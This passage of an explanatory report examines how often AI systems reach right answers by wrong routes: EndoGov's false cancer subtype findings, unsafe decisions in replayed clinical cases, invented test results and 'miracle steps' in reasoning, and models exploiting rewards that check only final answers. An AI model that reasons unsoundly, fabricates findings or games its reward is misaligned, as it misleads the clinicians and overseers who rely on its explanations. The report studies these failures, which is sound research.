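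The case for radiotherapy after surgery is weaker in low-risk patients. In several randomised trials that Koskas and colleagues review, pelvic radiotherapy reduced local recurrences but did not improve overall survival, and external beam treatment added long-term side effects. In one of those trials, doctors could often successfully treat a pelvic recurrence in women who had not previously had radiotherapy, so withholding it at first can keep an effective option available for later. Giustozzi and colleagues report that in long-term follow-up of another trial, radiation-induced cancers caused more deaths among younger women who had received radiotherapy.

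When two rules of equal priority conflict, EndoGov assigns the higher tier, which favours treatment. Its printed rules for stage IB MMRd tumours always conflict because stage IB means deep invasion, so EndoGov puts these patients in the high-intermediate tier instead of the intermediate one.

Both European guidelines place low-grade tumours of this kind without substantial spread into the vessels in the intermediate tier. The cautious default therefore changes the recommendation from brachytherapy to external beam radiotherapy. In the PORTEC-2 trial, which compared these two treatments in women with similar risk factors, fewer than 2% of patients in either group had a vaginal recurrence within five years, and those who received brachytherapy had a better quality of life.

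EndoGov nevertheless matched the reference tier for all 119 MMRd patients on the soft path. Either the reference labels depart from the guideline in the same way, or the software does not follow the printed table.

The soft path also placed many NSMP patients too high. Dai and colleagues count 16 of its 22 errors as over-classifications, but their own breakdown shows 20:

| Correct tier | Tier assigned | Patients |
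|---|---|---|
| Low | Intermediate | 9 |
| Low | High-intermediate | 7 |
| Intermediate | High-intermediate | 3 |
| High-intermediate | High | 1 |
| High-intermediate | Intermediate | 2 |

The 16 patients were all low-risk. Nine might have been offered brachytherapy and seven external beam radiotherapy, although the guideline recommends neither treatment for this group.

Dai and colleagues describe this upward bias as consistent with their cautious approach, but the tie-breaking rule cannot have caused it, because the two printed rules for NSMP tumours never apply to the same patient and so never conflict. Some errors may have come from the pathology agent, which often confused grades 2 and 3. Reading a stage IA tumour as grade 3 would move a low-risk patient to the intermediate tier. No printed NSMP rule assigns the high-intermediate tier, so the errors that put ten patients there probably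 came from the language model or from logic missing from the table.

This caution did not protect the 14 high-risk CPTAC patients whose p53abn tumours the system had missed.

Doctors can also test again before deciding whether to treat. Concin and colleagues recommend sequencing *TP53* when the p53 stain is unclear. Checking a surprising p53abn result the same way would be far less of a burden than weeks of radiotherapy and six cycles of chemotherapy.

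Dai and colleagues simulated a policy of sending every CPTAC case with a confidence below 1.0 to a human reviewer. The policy caught all 15 of the system's errors in that cohort, but only by referring 82% of the patients. It would not have referred a case with a false p53abn finding, because the hard rule would have given that case a confidence of 1.0.

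## How often do AI systems reach the right answer by a wrong route?

In published studies, the share of right answers reached by a wrong route ranges from about 2% to 76%, mostly because researchers define a wrong route differently. It can be an unsafe decision, a false statement anywhere in an explanation, an unproved step, or a false finding on which the answer rests. Only the last makes the label correct by coincidence in the strict sense, and few studies count it separately.

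### Three hundred medical cases replayed in steps

Chen and colleagues measured how safe an AI system's decisions are as it works toward a correct diagnosis. They collected the records of 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital and 96 from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records, along with 108 short teaching cases from the benchmark in *ASCENT* (2026). Software replayed each case in order. At every checkpoint, usually a day with new test results, the AI system received only the evidence available by then. It had to give a diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and the next stage of care, such as discharge.

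An AI judge rated each decision for clinical acceptability and, separately, for potential harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Decisions with a harm rating of 2 or 3 counted as "potentially unsafe". To correct the judge's errors, people with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of 300 complete runs, with three raters per run, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The table gives the corrected rates, with 95% intervals, for runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

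| Source | Runs with a potentially unsafe decision | Runs with a clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

In the Chinese cases, 11.3% of these runs contained a decision that could have caused severe harm, such as death or permanent disability. The harm is hypothetical because the systems worked on old patient records.

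The percentages overstate the differences between the three sources because two of the safer systems ran only on the Chinese cases. Counting only the three systems that ran on all three sources raises the Chinese figure to 63.6% and leaves the other two unchanged.

Longer cases also give a system more chances to go wrong. Before the final decision, Chinese cases had an average of 3.8 decisions, MIMIC-IV cases 4.8 and ASCENT cases 1.7. If every decision carried the same independent risk, the rates for the three shared systems would imply a risk per decision of 24%, 26% and 26%. This is a rough calculation from the published counts, which Chen and colleagues did not make themselves. The teaching cases may look safest mainly because they are short.

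OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates the GPT-6 series, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs contained a potentially unsafe decision. The systems also ranked differently on accuracy than on safety. Google's Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (84.4% against 78.7% by the AI judge's uncorrected ratings), but a larger share of its successful runs contained a potentially unsafe decision (91.4% against 73.0%).

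The corrected figures for individual systems are less direct than the overall ones. Chen and colleagues did not sample runs by system, so each figure depends on the assumption that the AI judge made similar errors for every system.

### Unsafe steps and false premises

An unsafe decision made before a correct diagnosis did not necessarily contribute to it. In the Chinese cases, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action (42.0% of failures), followed by settling on a conclusion too early (15.0%). For example, a system might fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day and later correctly diagnose coronary artery disease. The omission could harm the patient, but the diagnosis does not depend on it.

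The replay method also limits how much a bad decision can affect the diagnosis. Each record plays out as it did in the hospital, so the AI system receives the results of the tests the real doctors ordered, whether or not it requested them. An early mistake can influence the diagnosis only because the system also receives its own earlier decisions as input. In EndoGov, by contrast, a false p53abn finding directly determined the risk tier.

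The 55.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a false premise leads to a right diagnosis. It isn't an upper limit either, because a false premise that endangers nobody does not count as unsafe.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments came closer to measuring a wrong route. They gave five systems the whole record at every checkpoint, including later test results, and asked what to do at that point in the patient's stay. In 51.2% of decisions before the final one, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. They reached an acceptable diagnosis about as often as in the step-by-step replay (77.8% against 77.4%). But the AI judge found an unacceptable decision in 88.7% of runs, compared with 55.3% in the replay, a difference that an evaluation of final diagnoses alone would have missed.

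### How reliable are the ratings?

Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the AI judge and the physicians with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 for whether a decision was unacceptable and 0.21 for whether it was potentially unsafe. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. These rates and the kappa of 0.21 imply that the two agreed on whether a decision was potentially unsafe about 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

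Clinicians also disagree about harm. When all ten raters assessed the same 50 suspected errors, their kappa for potential harm was 0.16. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be on cases that have no settled answer.

Narrower questions produce better agreement. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three AI raters each checked 552 specific criteria and matched an expert on 93–95% of them. This raw agreement includes matches by chance, so it is not directly comparable with a kappa.

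An AI judge can also be too lenient. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 500 medical questions for which experts had written out the reasoning steps. Experts gave the models' reasoning average scores between 0.453 and 0.759. An AI judge without the experts' steps gave scores between 0.823 and 0.907, which correlated weakly with the experts' scores (0.01 to 0.27). When a judge had the steps to compare against, the correlation rose to 0.68 to 0.87.

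### What happened after a correction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback could return a system to a safe route. They stopped runs at the first error the AI judge had found and continued each run in several ways. The table gives physician-corrected results for 150 such errors.

| Feedback to the system | Original error gone at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
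|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A rejection without an explanation fixed hardly more errors than no feedback. A full explanation fixed most errors, but only 39.6% of cases ended with the error gone, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following the correction after new evidence had made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explanation, compared with 13% after a rejection alone.

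The physicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, the explanation's advantage over a bare rejection was slightly larger, at 54 percentage points instead of 49, and the increase in new problems was about the same.

### Medical answers and the arguments for them

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of written reasoning that closely matches a false trigger. The reasoning includes an invented result for AFP, a tumour marker in the blood, uses that result in later steps, and still ends in the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour. The researchers planted such errors to test automatic checkers, so their data do not show how often models make them. They prompted 20 models, some specialised in medicine, to act as checkers, and the best scored 75.4 out of 100 at telling wrong steps from right ones. A small model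 trained for the task scored 86.6 but missed nearly half the errors in which a necessary earlier step was absent.

Other researchers have counted errors that arise naturally. Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, scored four chatbots' answers separately from their arguments. Each chatbot answered 11 standard questions about the quality of each of ten medical studies. Of the 440 answers, 321 (73%) were right for a sound reason and 13 (3%) were right for a wrong reason. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave seven of those 13.

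In one typical error about blinding, a chatbot concluded that because whoever performed test A did not know the result of test B, whoever performed test B did not know the result of test A. But the instructions asked for the answer before the reason, so the written reason may not have produced the answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would give a right answer with an invalid argument low marks for reasoning, but cautions against treating the argument as the cause of the answer.

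Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a much higher rate in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, which tested language models to screen for rheumatoid arthritis. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), one model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its explanations. If both figures cover the same patients, between 66% and 72% of the correct diagnoses had an incorrect step in their explanations.

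Many such steps may have no bearing on the answer. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) includes an analysis of one model's reasoning on 100 questions, with some steps marked as critical:

| | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, all | 63 of 337 (19%) | 208 of 444 (47%) |
| Wrong steps, critical only | 3 of 103 (3%) | 32 of 67 (48%) |

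The reasoning behind correct answers contained many errors, but only three were in the most important steps. All three were misread images, so they are the most similar of these cases to EndoGov's false subtypes.

Training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's written solutions to medical exam questions. Its accuracy, based on the most common answer in 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its reasoning steps that an AI judge marked as wrong rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, that share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

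A clinician who rated 150 steps without knowing which model had written them found the same pattern, with errors rising from 27.4% to 40.7%. But the clinician found errors in only 2.4% of the stronger model's steps, whereas the AI judge found them in 17.3%, so the direction of the change is better established than the exact rates.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model learned an expert's style without the knowledge behind it, and an exam that checks only the chosen option cannot detect this. Many of the extra right answers came from questions where the correct option had already been the small model's second most common choice. Larger models showed a smaller increase in errors. In one weak model, Mistral-7B, both accuracy and reasoning improved.

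Other evidence suggests that models usually reason about as well as they diagnose. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored diagnosis and reasoning for 3,033 combinations of model and case, and the two scores never differed by three points or more. This does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. The models wrote their explanations to justify the diagnoses they had given, and one false finding in a good explanation may barely change its score.

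Overall ratings can also miss individual bad decisions. In *ASCENT*, experts rated models' reasoning on 20 problems, and every model averaged at least 2 out of 3. On cases from the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues found a potentially unsafe decision in 39.6% of successful runs.

### Right answers in mathematics

Mathematics allows firmer counts, because the final answer is easy to check and experts can usually agree on whether a step is valid. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) tested models on 50 problems:

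| Model | Right answer, sound solution | Right answer, wrong solution | Wrong solutions as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 23 | 3 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 4 | 100% |

All the models reach about the same number of right answers by unsound reasoning, but these make up a much smaller share of the best model's right answers than of the worst model's, because the best model has many more sound solutions. Some of the problems ask whether something is possible, so a model can correctly answer "no" for a bad reason.

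*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* reports higher rates for some strong 2025 models. GPT-5 gave a faulty solution in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. But the researchers chose the questions because a small model had reached the right answers only through faulty reasoning, so these are not general rates.

They also sorted the small model's faulty solutions by type and assigned 131 labels. Of these, 73 were for gaps in the argument, such as testing a few cases and assuming the pattern always holds. Another 21 were for "miracle steps", where the right answer appears without a derivation.

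Only the remaining 37 closely resemble a false trigger. In 15, the error did not affect the answer, as when a solver finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*. In the other 22, an invalid method happened to give the right number. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, the correct answer, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4 when the correct answer is 9/16.

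*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad problems, found that models more often used an example or trial and error instead of a proof when the problem had a final answer. Problems with easily checked answers may therefore encourage these substitutes, which checking the answer cannot detect.

### Does rewarding right answers improve the reasoning?

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, a *process reward* scores the steps, and a hybrid system combines both.

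*VeriGate* (2026) describes weaknesses in both outcome and process rewards. Outcome rewards are reliable when the answer can be checked, but they don't indicate which steps were useful. Process rewards do, but they usually come from another trained model, which can be wrong and which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes the case that outcome rewards are enough to encourage sound reasoning. In the training method it analyses, the strength of the push towards or away from an attempt is its *advantage*:

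advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a share *p* of attempts uses sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability *α* and unsound reasoning with probability *β*. If *σ* is the standard deviation, then over many attempts:

- average advantage of sound attempts = (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*
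- average advantage of unsound attempts = −*p*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever *α* is greater than *β*, even though the reward ignores the steps. How strongly it does so depends on how often unsound reasoning succeeds. In this invented example, 40% of attempts are sound and 90% of those give the right answer:

| | Unsound reasoning right 30% of the time | Unsound reasoning right 85% of the time |
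|---|---|---|
| Average advantage, sound attempts | +0.72 | +0.09 |
| Average advantage, unsound attempts | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| Advantage of an unsound attempt with a right answer | +0.92 | +0.39 |

The last row shows why other researchers worry. An unsound attempt that happens to give the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. If unsound reasoning is right as often as sound reasoning, as with a reasoning shortcut, training doesn't favor either one.

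A model that has memorised answers can often get them right despite unsound reasoning. In the study of miracle steps, the researchers had the small model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test, and for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step. This is consistent with the model having recalled those answers, but does not prove it.

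The researchers then trained two versions of the model, one with outcome rewards and one with scores based on a marking scheme for each problem. They gave each version 1,024 attempts at every problem in a 2024 American mathematics competition:

| | Outcome reward | Marking-scheme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one right answer and a sound solution | 26.7% | 62.6% |

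Across the researchers' tests, the marking scheme reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to more detailed solutions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final solutions, but a human check found no sign that it favoured either version. In the experiment, outcome rewards left more faulty solutions than the alternative did, but because it compared two trained versions with each other, it does not show whether outcome rewards made the original model's reasoning worse.

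*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests written reasoning by having a second model work out the answer from it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that models that learn from their own correct answers may appear to learn sound reasoning while repeating flawed arguments.

Outcome rewards have nevertheless worked well after training on good reasoning. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned medical guidelines into small programs, used them to generate worked examples and trained a model on those examples. They then rewarded it only for right answers. The model averaged 58.8% accuracy on four medical tests, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 56.2% for a version trained with process rewards. Physicians also preferred its explanations. The worked examples may account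 for much of the gain, so these results don't isolate the effect of the type of reward.

Some developers reward both the answer and the reasoning. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems and rewards the right answer, a proof that a checker accepts, and agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the answer. A model that submits an invalid proof loses part of its reward even if its answer is right. However, the checker does not verify every sentence of the written reasoning.

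### Classifiers that relied on the wrong cue

Image classifiers are well-known early examples of AI systems that reached right answers from the wrong evidence. The pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues tested in 2018 scored high partly because it could detect differences between hospitals in the X-rays. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues discussed such behaviour as *shortcut learning*.

Later work found a similar problem in models that use hospital records. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events during a hospital stay. In 37 of them, the models used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after the patient left. Such a model can score well on old records, but a doctor could not use it at the bedside because the codes would not exist yet.

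Language models can also answer correctly while disregarding the reference material supplied with the question. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) lists this as one of three main types of error but gives no rate for it.

### Which rates can be compared?

The table gives each main result as a share of right answers. The EndoGov and physics figures come from results described earlier.

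| Study | What counts as a wrong route | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| EndoGov, 541 patients | A false trigger | 2.4% (12 of 510) |
| EndoGov, 95 patients | A wrong subtype | 6.3% (5 of 80) |
| Leucuța and colleagues | A wrong reason | 3.9% (13 of 334) |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | A false step | 16% (24 of 154) |
| Maharana and colleagues | A clinically incorrect step | 66–72% |
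| Chen and colleagues | A potentially unsafe decision | 39.6–76.2% |

The safest comparisons are within a single study, where the questions and raters stay the same. Examples are Jiang and colleagues' results before and after training, the two reward methods in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues' three shared systems after accounting for case length.

The results from Leucuța and colleagues, Yeadon and colleagues and the 50 mathematics problems are roughly comparable, because each is a count of whole answers based on whether the argument is sound. However, a chatbot can more easily guess a correct "yes" or "no" than the correct answer to a physics problem.

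Error rates per step do not belong in the table because they can understate how many right answers contain an error. Before training, Jiang and colleagues' model made errors in 22.1% of its steps on questions it answered correctly, and its solutions averaged about nine steps. If the errors were independent, nearly 90% of those answers would contain at least one. Chen and colleagues' rates measure danger to patients, so they are not comparable with the others.

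The share of right answers reached by a wrong route also differs from the share of wrong routes that lead to a right answer. In EndoGov's main test, 2.4% of right answers came from a wrong route, but by the count in the paper's discussion section, 100% of wrong routes led to a right answer. In the physics test, 16% of right answers came from a wrong route, and 22% of wrong routes led to a right answer.

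## When is an error that changes nothing a sign of good design?

An error that changes nothing is a sign of good design if the system's designers built in a safeguard to absorb that kind of error, and the safeguard would work again in the next case. EndoGov's twelve false triggers do not meet this standard, although its rules do protect patients against a different source of error, misleading tissue. There are still strong reasons to tolerate errors in early stages, and demanding that every finding be right would be a mistake.

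### Engineers expect parts to fail

An engineer who needs a reliable depot does not wait for a perfect scanner. She can install three ordinary ones and follow the majority. Suppose each scanner wrongly outputs "battery" for a share *p* of battery-free parcels, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two scanners err on the same parcel:

P(majority wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

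If *p* is 1%, the majority is wrong for only 0.03% of these parcels. If only one scanner misreads a steel flask, the majority is still right, whatever the parcel weighs.

The calculation depends on the scanners failing independently, and copies of a system often don't. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this assumption on software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed together far more often than independent programs would.

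Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 versions on a million test inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

The published counts suggest that voting could not remove errors that two members of a group shared. Eighteen versions had between 100 and 1,000 failures each. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, 31% of groups would contain at least two of them, and the average group would fail 131 times, which matches the measured average. In the most common mistake, many agents used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Voting did remove errors that only one version made, so the worst group failed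 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this with *redundancy effectiveness*, the reduction in error from voting divided by the reduction expected if failures were independent. Suppose 0.4% of the depot's battery-free parcels contain an object that causes all three scanners to report a battery, and each scanner's total error rate is still 1%. The majority is then wrong for 0.41% of these parcels. Voting cuts the error rate by 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.97 if failures were independent, so its redundancy effectiveness is 61%.

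EndoGov's three agents do not provide this kind of redundancy, because they examine different evidence and only the molecular agent reports the subtype, so the other two cannot outvote it. Dai and colleagues suggest that validation partly buffers the molecular agent's errors, but this suggestion lacks a mechanism because the validator starts from the same reports.

The closest thing to a backup is the rule that puts every stage III tumour in the high tier. If the molecular agent mistakes a stage III p53abn tumour for NSMP, this rule still gives the right tier, so it protects against a missed trigger. It doesn't protect against a false p53abn or POLEmut finding, because the rules for those subtypes take priority over it.

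### Errors that leave the route unchanged

Researchers on self-driving cars have another reason to tolerate errors. A car's perception system makes many mistakes that could not affect its driving, but standard accuracy scores count them the same as dangerous ones. Missing a distant parked car lowers the score as much as missing a car braking just ahead.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring perception by its effect on the planned route. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict a car's path from the objects around it. The network makes one prediction from the true objects and another from the detected ones, and the score is the difference between the two. A falsely detected car parked at the roadside barely changes the prediction, while one in the lane ahead changes it a lot. When this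 score and a standard one disagreed, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the effect in physical units. For a phantom object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake:

braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

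A car approaching a stationary phantom at 8 metres per second from 25 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would need to brake only gently, at 1.4 metres per second squared. The speed lost is the average braking multiplied by the phantom's duration. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 kilometres per hour. On two large collections of driving data, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for concern. A team that tried to fix every error would work mostly on mistakes of little consequence.

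Scoring by effect can also reveal dangerous errors. *EPSM* (2025) reports that its safety score identified critical errors that standard accuracy measures had missed.

A score based only on the final tier would be perfect on the twelve false triggers. But Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that an unchanged decision can hide a changed calculation. In their example, a car can drive on or brake hard. It loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 5 for braking. The cone is beside the car's path, but the perception system places it in the path, so the car brakes. The middle row below adds a smaller error to their example.

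| Perceived chance that the cone is in the path | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Advantage of driving on | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (true position) | 0 | 5 | 5 | Drive on |
| 30% | 3 | 5 | 2 | Drive on |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | −5 | Brake |

In the middle row, the error leaves the route unchanged but removes more than half the advantage, and a slightly larger error would make the car brake unnecessarily. Li and Yang therefore split each error into a *planning-critical* part, which changes the advantage, and a *planning-invariant* part, which does not. They score the change in the calculation even if the route stays the same.

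A car also replans continually, so a later camera frame can correct an earlier mistake. Kaul and colleagues' method leaves out this feedback, and they warn that it cannot replace tests in which the car responds to its own errors. EndoGov assigns a tier once, and nothing in its design triggers a recheck.

Scoring an error by its effect is sound if the score covers the situations in which the error could occur. Philion and colleagues average their score over thousands of moments of driving, so an error that is harmless on an empty road is also scored on a busy one, where it could do harm. A test on twelve patients, nearly all of whom belonged in the tier that the error imposed, is more like a test on an empty road. A fair score for a false p53abn finding would average its effect over all the NSMP patients who might receive one.

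### When a true belief is true by luck

The simplest argument for tolerating these errors is that patients need the right treatment and gain nothing from a well-reasoned mistake. A patient should prefer a system that is right for 95% of patients despite many wrong findings to one that is right for 90% with sound findings, provided the figures hold for patients like her. The twelve correct labels do not show that a system's accuracy will hold for other patients.

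Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that satisfy this definition but do not seem to be knowledge, because the belief is true by luck. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins. His belief is justified, but it is true because of his own job and coins, and his evidence was about Jones.

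A doctor who reads a false p53abn finding for a stage III patient is in Smith's position. The finding gives her a reason to believe that the patient is at high risk, which is true, but because of the stage. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) identifies a similar problem in AI agents whose software treats generated statements as observations. In EndoGov, an uncertain RNA match can enter the rule table as a plain "p53abn".

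*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ernest Sosa's distinction between success through competence and success by luck to AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. An archer may hit the target because of her skill, or because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and a second blew it back.

Engineers can apply the *safety condition* here by checking whether a belief formed in the same way could easily have been false. The answer depends on what they allow to vary. If the stage III patient stays the same and her p53 result changes from abnormal to normal, the label is fairly safe, because she still belongs in the high tier and the rules still put her there. If the false p53abn result stays the same and the patient changes to one with an early tumour, the label becomes false. The first result can somewhat reassure a doctor treating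 the stage III patient, but a hospital deciding whether to use the system needs to consider the second.

Reliabilists would object that this is too strict. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. EndoGov was right for 94.3% of patients in its main test, so a doctor could reasonably trust its tier without checking the subtype.

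It is hard to decide which process produced the label. EndoGov was far more accurate on the DNA route than on the RNA route, and in ordinary practice most false p53abn findings would probably lead to the wrong tier. A sensible reliabilist would judge reliability by the narrowest group of cases that the user can recognise. The doctor can see which route the system took, so she should rely on the figure for that route, but nobody could blame her for trusting a false finding that she cannot recognise as false. The developers can compare findings with reference labels, so they should do so whatever the overall figure is.

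Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that a system must do more than match a reference label to be right. It must also express appropriate uncertainty, be clinically useful and leave people with real oversight. Gitau's example is software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow, which doctors count to help diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Experts disagree about borderline cells, so a high score shows agreement with one group's standard. If the software gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell but reports only "plasma cell", doctors don't see a doubt that could affect whether a patient has chemotherapy.

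EndoGov was overconfident on its hard path. It made 31 errors in its main test, 22 of them on the soft path, so nine of its 279 hard-path labels were wrong. It reported a confidence of 1.0 for all 279, when about 0.97 would have matched its accuracy. Better calibration would not eliminate labels that are correct by luck, because a system could report 0.97, be right 97% of the time and still reach some of those correct labels through false findings.

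### Five tests for tolerance

The weight of the 35-kilogram parcel keeps the flask inside from doing harm in a depot with one scanner, and the vote does the same in a depot with three. The differences between these depots suggest five tests.

| Test | Three scanners that vote | EndoGov's rules after a false p53abn finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the designers intend the protection for this fault? | Yes | No, they intended p53abn to decide the tier |
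| Does it work independently of the fault? | Yes, unless the scanners share a weakness | The validator does not; the stage and tumour-type rules do |
| Does it hold in similar cases? | Yes, for parcels of any weight | Only if the patient already belongs in the imposed tier |
| Has anyone tested it by injecting the fault? | The depot can do this easily | Dai and colleagues describe no such test |
| Does it report when it acts? | Yes, if the depot records disagreements | No, true and false findings produce the same kind of entry |

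Whether a protection was intended matters mainly because people maintain the protections they know they rely on. Suppose the depot's managers set the 30-kilogram limit to suit the people who load aircraft, then bought lifting equipment and raised it to 40 kilograms. The flask in the 35-kilogram parcel would now cause an error, and nobody would have thought to check. Changes to a cancer guideline can remove an accidental protection in the same way.

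Independence alone is not enough. The depot's weight rule is independent of the scanner because the scales work separately, but it does not protect light parcels. EndoGov's stage rule is also independent but leaves some cases unprotected. It would lose some of that independence under the 2023 staging system, in which a p53abn finding can change the stage.

The most important test is whether the protection holds in similar cases, and fault injection can check this directly. The depot could make one scanner output "battery" for 1,000 random battery-free parcels and count how many change route. For EndoGov, researchers could change the subtype of every correctly recognised NSMP patient to p53abn and run the rules again. Of the 176 such patients, the 33 already in the high tier would stay there, and most of the other 143 would probably move up. This test would need only archived records.

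A protection that corrects errors without reporting them can make a system more dangerous than it would be with no protection. Suppose one of the three scanners breaks and outputs "battery" for every parcel. The majority is then wrong whenever either of the other two makes a false detection, which happens for 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% of battery-free parcels. That is about twice the false-detection rate of a single working scanner. If the depot records disagreements between scanners, staff will notice the broken one within a few parcels.

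EndoGov also keeps records, but for a different purpose. Its validator logged 261 interventions among 541 patients, and 166 of those interventions enforced the p53abn rule. They include every patient whose result the rule decided, so the log does not distinguish the eight who had no p53abn tumour from the others.

The *POLE* rule does much better against misleading tissue, which Dai and colleagues designed it to tolerate. On the DNA route, the mutation result does not depend on the tissue image. The rule held when the researchers inserted contradictory tissue reports, and the validator recorded 28 cases of rewriting a label to follow it. This is designed tolerance by all five tests, although it assumes that the mutation finding is true. A system can therefore be designed to tolerate one error and be lucky with another, so anyone claiming tolerance should specify the error. For example, EndoGov's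 cautious default guards against underestimating risk, so it cannot help a patient when a false finding exaggerates their risk.

### Why luck looks like skill

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The students knew the odds the decision-maker had faced. In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. The same decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

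Across seven such pairs of cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons and the failure higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer from memory, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

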